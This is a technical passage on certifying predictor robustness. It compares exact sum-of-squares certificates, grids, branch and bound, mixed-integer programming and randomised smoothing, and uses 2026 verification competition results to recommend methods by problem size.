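Suppose rounding changes the multiplier of 1 − x² to 0.4999 in a proof that the margin 1 + x is nonnegative. The remainder is then 0.5001 + x + 0.4999x², whose Gram matrix has determinant −10⁻⁸, so it is not a sum of squares. Adding 2 × 10⁻⁸ times the identity 1 = ½(1 + x²) + ½(1 − x²) repairs the proof by making the determinant positive, but lowers the bound from 0 to −2 × 10⁻⁸. With a margin of 1.1 + x, the bound would still be positive after this repair. The worst-case value of 1 + x is exactly zero, so the repaired proof leaves the check undecided.

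The price of such a repair depends on the region. On a box, raising every eigenvalue of the main Gram matrix by ε lowers the bound by Nε, where N is the number of rows. On a ball it costs only (k + 1)ε at order k. For the aircraft band, with y = ‖s‖² and order two, the identity is

3 = (1 + y + y²) + (2 + y)(1 − y),

so the cost is 3ε rather than 10ε. Henrion and colleagues also show that the repair is unavailable if the box is described only by the linear constraints 1 ± xᵢ ≥ 0. At order k, a linear constraint times a sum of squares has degree at most 2k − 1, so nothing can cancel the terms of degree 2k that the repair adds. Describing the box by 1 − xᵢ² ≥ 0 avoids the problem.

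Rounding therefore fails mainly when the worst-case margin is zero or nearly zero. The lower edge of the parabolic band needs a multiplier of exactly 1, and with 0.9999999 the Gram matrix has a negative diagonal entry. Higher solver precision helps if the margin is small but positive. If it is exactly zero, one has to recover the exact structure of the solution, for example by recognising 0.9999999 as 1. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (2026) handles singular matrices separately for this reason. An irrational optimum, such as the upper edge's 1 − √3/2, has no rational certificate, but a slightly smaller rational bound usually does.

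The final check should not share code with the search. *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* (2026) describes a program that reads only the certificate files, compares the two sides of the identity monomial by monomial and tests each matrix by exact elimination. For more assurance, Magron and colleagues run the check in the proof assistant Coq. The search took 4.8 seconds on a six-variable polynomial from the proof of Kepler's conjecture, and the check took 26.4 seconds.

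### When the certified model differs from the deployed one

An exact certificate proves a claim about one function on one region. If the deployed margin differs from the certified margin by at most δ throughout that region, a certified lower bound of t ≥ δ also proves that the deployed margin is nonnegative, but this proof needs a value for δ.

*Floating-point arithmetic* is one source of difference. If each operation has relative error at most κ, a computed sum of n products differs from the exact sum by at most nκ/(1 − nκ) times the sum of the products' absolute values. For a linear score difference with 784 weights of average absolute value 0.05 and pixel values between 0 and 1, that sum is at most 39.2. In single precision, κ is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the error is at most 0.002. In half precision, κ is about 0.0005 and the bound rises above 24, which is too large to be useful, although typical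 errors are far smaller. In a deep network, later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones. Khalife and colleagues point to logic-based verifiers that can account for round-off. Without such an analysis, a certificate with a margin of 10⁻⁶ gives little assurance about a network that runs in low precision.

A *polynomial surrogate* is a polynomial that stands in for a non-polynomial predictor. Suppose the true margin is 0.7 − tanh(v) for v between 0 and 1, and the surrogate replaces tanh(v) with v − v³/3. This polynomial is at most 2/3 on that interval, so sums of squares can certify a margin of 0.033. But tanh(1) is 0.762, so the true margin at v = 1 is −0.062, and the predictor is wrong there even though the certificate is valid for the surrogate. Any proven bound on the surrogate's error would be at least 0.095, and subtracting it from the certified margin would leave the check undecided.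 The largest error at a set of test points can't replace a proven bound, because the error may be larger elsewhere.

*The region* may also leave out changes that occur in practice. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1, but shifting an image by one pixel can change the pixels along a sharp edge by almost 1. A proof over the ball doesn't cover such shifts. One can test a region by collecting real pairs of original and altered inputs, such as repeated measurements of the same object, and counting how many altered inputs fall outside it. If none of 300 independent pairs has an altered input outside the region, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of such changes leave it. This bound applies only to the conditions under which the pairs were collected.

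## Choosing between sum-of-squares and other verifiers

The main alternatives to sum-of-squares certificates are grids, linear bounds combined with case splitting, mixed-integer programming and randomised smoothing. They differ in what they prove, which predictors and regions they handle, how large a problem they can solve and how they fail. The yearly neural network verification competition provides evidence about most of these alternatives, but not about sum-of-squares certificates.

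### Grids with a Lipschitz constant

A grid can prove containment if the margin has a known Lipschitz constant Λ, so that

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ Λ‖x − x′‖

throughout the region. Suppose that every point of the region lies within distance h of a grid point. If μ is the lowest margin on the grid, the margin is at least μ − Λh everywhere, so the predictor passes when μ ≥ Λh.

For a box of half-width ε in n dimensions, cut each side into k equal parts and put a grid point at the centre of each of the kⁿ cells. With distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate, h = ε/k. The proof then needs k ≥ Λε/μ, or about

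(Λε/μ)ⁿ

points. A different arrangement of points cannot improve on this count. If some point x were farther than μ/Λ from every grid point, a margin with the same Lipschitz constant could equal μ on the whole grid and still be negative at x. Cubes of half-width μ/Λ around the grid points must therefore cover the box, and comparing volumes gives the same formula.

If Λε/μ = 100, a grid needs a million points in three variables and 10²⁰ in ten. A sound grid is therefore practical for the aircraft band, where even a million points around each of the 1,350 data points would take only minutes. The count also grows as the margin shrinks. The margin (x − 0.35)² + 0.0001 on the interval from −1 to 1 has Λ = 2.7 and a minimum of 0.0001, so a grid may need 27,000 points to prove that it is positive, which is obvious from the formula.

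The constant Λ needs a proof. For a polynomial on a box, bounding each partial derivative term by term is enough, but a bound twice as large requires 2ⁿ times as many points. An adaptive grid avoids some of this work by accepting a cell of half-width h if the margin at its centre is at least Λh, and subdividing only the cells that fail.

Sampling without a Lipschitz constant can give accurate answers, but it cannot prove that a property holds. SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, estimates the extremes of a network's outputs by sampling and local optimisation. Its developer describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. According to Ladner and colleagues, it decided every instance in two benchmarks whose networks have two and four inputs. On a set of image generators with five inputs, it lost more points from two penalties than it gained from 19 correct answers.

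### Branch and bound with linear relaxations

Branch and bound can tighten the result of bound propagation by splitting neurons instead of boxes. If a neuron's weighted input v can have either sign, the method considers v ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0 separately, and the neuron is exactly linear in each case.

In the earlier example with two neurons on a square, x₁ = max(u₁ + u₂, 0) and x₂ = max(u₁ − u₂, 0). The linear relaxation bounded x₁ + x₂ by 3, although the true maximum is 2. Three cases close the gap:

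- If u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0, then x₁ = 0, and the linear bound on the other neuron gives x₂ ≤ ½(u₁ − u₂) + 1 ≤ 2.
- If u₁ + u₂ ≥ 0 and u₁ − u₂ ≥ 0, then x₁ + x₂ = 2u₁ ≤ 2.
- If u₁ + u₂ ≥ 0 and u₁ − u₂ ≤ 0, then x₁ + x₂ = u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2.

This proves that the margin 2 − x₁ − x₂ is non-negative, which no order of the sum-of-squares hierarchy can prove with the earlier encoding.

Splitting all the undecided neurons makes the network linear in each case, so this method is complete in exact arithmetic. However, k undecided neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases. Splitting the input region can be easier when there are few inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks.

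The leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient ascent and incorporates the constraints from each split into those bounds. It runs on graphics processors and supports other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. Branch and bound usually fails by running out of time, which leaves the check undecided.

### Mixed-integer programming

A *mixed-integer program* (MIP) gives each undecided neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If v lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the constraints

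x ≥ 0, x ≥ v, x ≤ ha and x ≤ v − l(1 − a)

describe the ReLU exactly: a = 1 forces x = v, and a = 0 forces x = 0.

The solver starts by letting a take any value from 0 to 1. The two upper limits on x then agree at a = (v − l)/(h − l), which gives

x ≤ h(v − l)/(h − l).

This is the same upper bound as in the linear relaxation, so a MIP solver starts with the same gap and closes it by fixing the values of a. Tighter limits l and h reduce the gap, so for small networks α,β-CROWN computes them by bound propagation before calling a MIP solver.

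The method suits networks with piecewise-linear activations and regions with flat faces. Its answer is exact up to the solver's numerical tolerance. Zhang and colleagues use it as the reference value for their semidefinite bounds, but note that the search becomes intractable on larger problems. If the solver runs out of time, it still has a lower bound on the margin, which may be enough to certify the predictor.

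### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f is most likely to give to an input x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate.

Suppose that this label is c and that its probability is p > ½. Moving x by a distance d shifts the noise distribution by d. Of all the sets of inputs that have probability p before the shift, a half-space facing away from it loses the most. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. This stays above ½, so g still returns c, whenever

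d < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The result is a certified ℓ₂ radius for any classifier, and the formula does not involve the number of inputs or neurons.

The probability p has to be estimated by sampling. If all N samples return c, then p ≥ α^(1/N) with confidence 1 − α. For α = 0.001, a thousand unanimous samples certify a radius of 2.46σ and 100,000 certify 3.81σ, so 100 times as much computation increases the radius by only 55%. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that researchers typically test such methods on 1% of the ImageNet validation images because sampling takes so long.

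Each certificate may be false with probability up to α. For 10,000 images and α = 0.001, up to ten certificates may be false on average. The guarantee also applies only to g, so the user must deploy g, which needs many evaluations of f for each prediction. Regions other than ℓ₂ balls can be harder to certify. For 784 pixels, the smallest ℓ₂ ball that contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 has radius 2.8. Even with 100,000 unanimous samples, certifying it requires σ of at least 0.73, which is very strong noise for pixel values between 0 and 1.

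### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, whose results Ladner and colleagues presented in Lisbon in July. None of the tools' descriptions mentions semidefinite programming or sums of squares. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that the organisers can use as a baseline. Scores are for the regular track, where the maximum is 2,400.

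| Tool | Main methods | Score | Instances decided, of 3,373 | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, MIP, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes (a kind of symmetric polytope), branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic-based search, linear programming | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
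| SuperSimple | Attack, linear bounds, no splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

The same three tools led the extended track, where α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600. The organisers report that linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors also performed best in 2025.

The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about the largest, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs. However, parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of those claims allow only a single pixel to change.

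Smaller networks can be harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained for certifiability, allowing 1,000 seconds per claim. It timed out on 5% of the 60,000 claims, and on 14% of those for the worst network. Progress on vision transformers appears to have stalled. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims in 2026, down from 125 the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

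Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer claims, but the scoring could not test them properly. A false proof loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which attacks succeeded. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its perfect score on this one is weak evidence that every claim is true.

The organisers eventually want to require a proof for every claim that a tool reports as true. A sum-of-squares certificate already meets this requirement after exact rounding. Requiring proofs would make it easier to trust a tool like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

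The results give little evidence of how sums of squares would have performed, because the benchmarks include few polynomial predictors and mostly use boxes as input regions, where a semidefinite method cannot take advantage of the shape of a Euclidean ball.

### The convex relaxation barrier

A linear relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be no tighter than the triangle around its graph, whatever slopes the verifier chooses. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) calls this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*, a term from a 2019 paper by Salman and co-authors.

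Zhang and colleagues use the barrier to argue for semidefinite methods. Requiring the moment matrix to be positive semidefinite imposes infinitely many linear constraints at once. If the resulting bound is tight enough, the verifier can skip branching, which can take exponential time.

The earlier example with random ±1 weights shows how many cases branching can require. It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1 and 100 neurons, and the goal is to bound the sum of the outputs. The linear relaxation gives a bound of at least 5,000 because it allows every neuron to output 50 at u = 0. The semidefinite bound is about 1,400. Every weighted input is zero at u = 0, so this point belongs to both cases of every split. After s splits, the relaxation still allows the unsplit neurons to contribute 50(100 − s) there. Matching the semidefinite bound therefore takes at least 72 splits along every path, or at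 least 2⁷² cases. This calculation keeps each neuron's original limits, but verifiers recompute them after a split, which can reduce the number of cases. Trained networks also have more structure than random ones.

Supporters of branch and bound reply that a loose relaxation matters little if the hardware can process enough cases. Results on the competition's sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, support this argument. SuperSimple proved 161 claims using linear bounds without splitting, while α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, proved 418 and refuted the other 662 within 20 seconds per claim. A first-order semidefinite program for these networks would have a matrix of only 159 rows, so this benchmark would be a fair test for a semidefinite tool.

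Network size also favors bound propagation. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider full semidefinite relaxations prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation handles millions. Semidefinite programs also need good bounds on the hidden neurons. Computing each bound with another semidefinite program takes too long, so in deep networks the bounds usually come from faster methods. However, Chiu and colleagues note that branch and bound typically becomes less effective as the radius of the input region grows, because more neurons become undecided.

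For neural networks with box-shaped input regions, current evidence favours branch and bound. The worst-case argument for semidefinite methods is correct, but no semidefinite tool has yet shown a comparable advantage on networks as large as those in the competition.

### Tighter relaxations in 2026

Linear methods can get past the barrier by using inequalities that involve several neurons. In the two-neuron example, the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 rules out the false solution in which both outputs are 1.5. Computing such inequalities for every group of neurons takes too long, so Shmuel and Katz select a few neurons with the rules that branch and bound uses to decide where to split. They added this method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on fully connected networks for handwritten digits. With it, Marabou solved 49% more queries, and its running time fell by 17%.

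Chiu and colleagues tighten the bounds for ℓ₂ balls. Their earlier method, SDP-CROWN, encloses each layer's possible weighted inputs in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, which can be very loose. Suppose the input region is the unit disc and the weighted inputs are v₁ = u₁ and v₂ = u₁ + 0.1u₂. Then v₁ and v₂ never differ by more than 0.1, but any axis-aligned ellipse centred at the origin that contains the reachable point (1, 1) also contains (1, −1), where they differ by 2.

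The new method keeps the equations that connect v to the previous layer, so it retains the narrow shape. The exact semidefinite condition would require a large dense matrix, so Chiu and colleagues replace it with scaled diagonal dominance, the condition behind the SDSOS certificates described earlier. Graphics processors can handle this condition efficiently. On five networks trained without a limit on their Lipschitz constants, the method improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier results. With branch and bound, the improvement was 27% to 63.5%. This suggests the two approaches work best together, using semidefinite reasoning to compute each bound and splitting to close the remaining gap.

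### Recommendations

The size limits in this table are rough. They reflect the matrix sizes, grid counts and running times given above and in earlier sections.

| Size | Predictor | Region | Checkable proof needed? | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Linear (degree one) | Ball, box or ellipsoid | Either | Dual-norm formula | It is exact and needs only arithmetic |
| Up to about 1,000 variables | Quadratic (degree two) | One ball or ellipsoid | Either | Order-one sum of squares | The S-lemma guarantees no relaxation gap |
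| Up to about 10 variables | Polynomial of degree 3 to 6 | Ball, ellipsoid or box | Yes | Sum of squares at order two or three, then exact rounding | The matrices have at most 286 rows, and the result is a short identity |
| Up to about 4 variables | Any, with a proven Lipschitz constant | Any | No | Adaptive grid | It needs no solver, and the number of points is still manageable |
| Hundreds of variables or more | Polynomial network of low degree | Box | No | Convexification with branch and bound | It never writes out the polynomial, whose sum-of-squares matrices would be too large |
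| Up to a few hundred neurons | ReLU network | Box | No | MIP or branch and bound | Both can prove or refute a claim |
| Thousands of neurons or more | ReLU network | Box | No | Branch and bound on graphics processors | It won the competition and has the best record on large networks |
| Up to a few hundred neurons | ReLU network | Box or ball | Yes | First-order semidefinite certificate, then exact rounding | One identity replaces a long list of cases, but the bound may be too loose |
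| Up to tens of thousands of neurons | ReLU network | ℓ₂ ball | No | Bound propagation with semidefinite multipliers | It avoids enclosing the ball in a much larger box |
| Any | Any classifier that the user can replace with a smoothed version | ℓ₂ ball | No, and a small chance of error is acceptable | Randomised smoothing | It only needs to evaluate the classifier |
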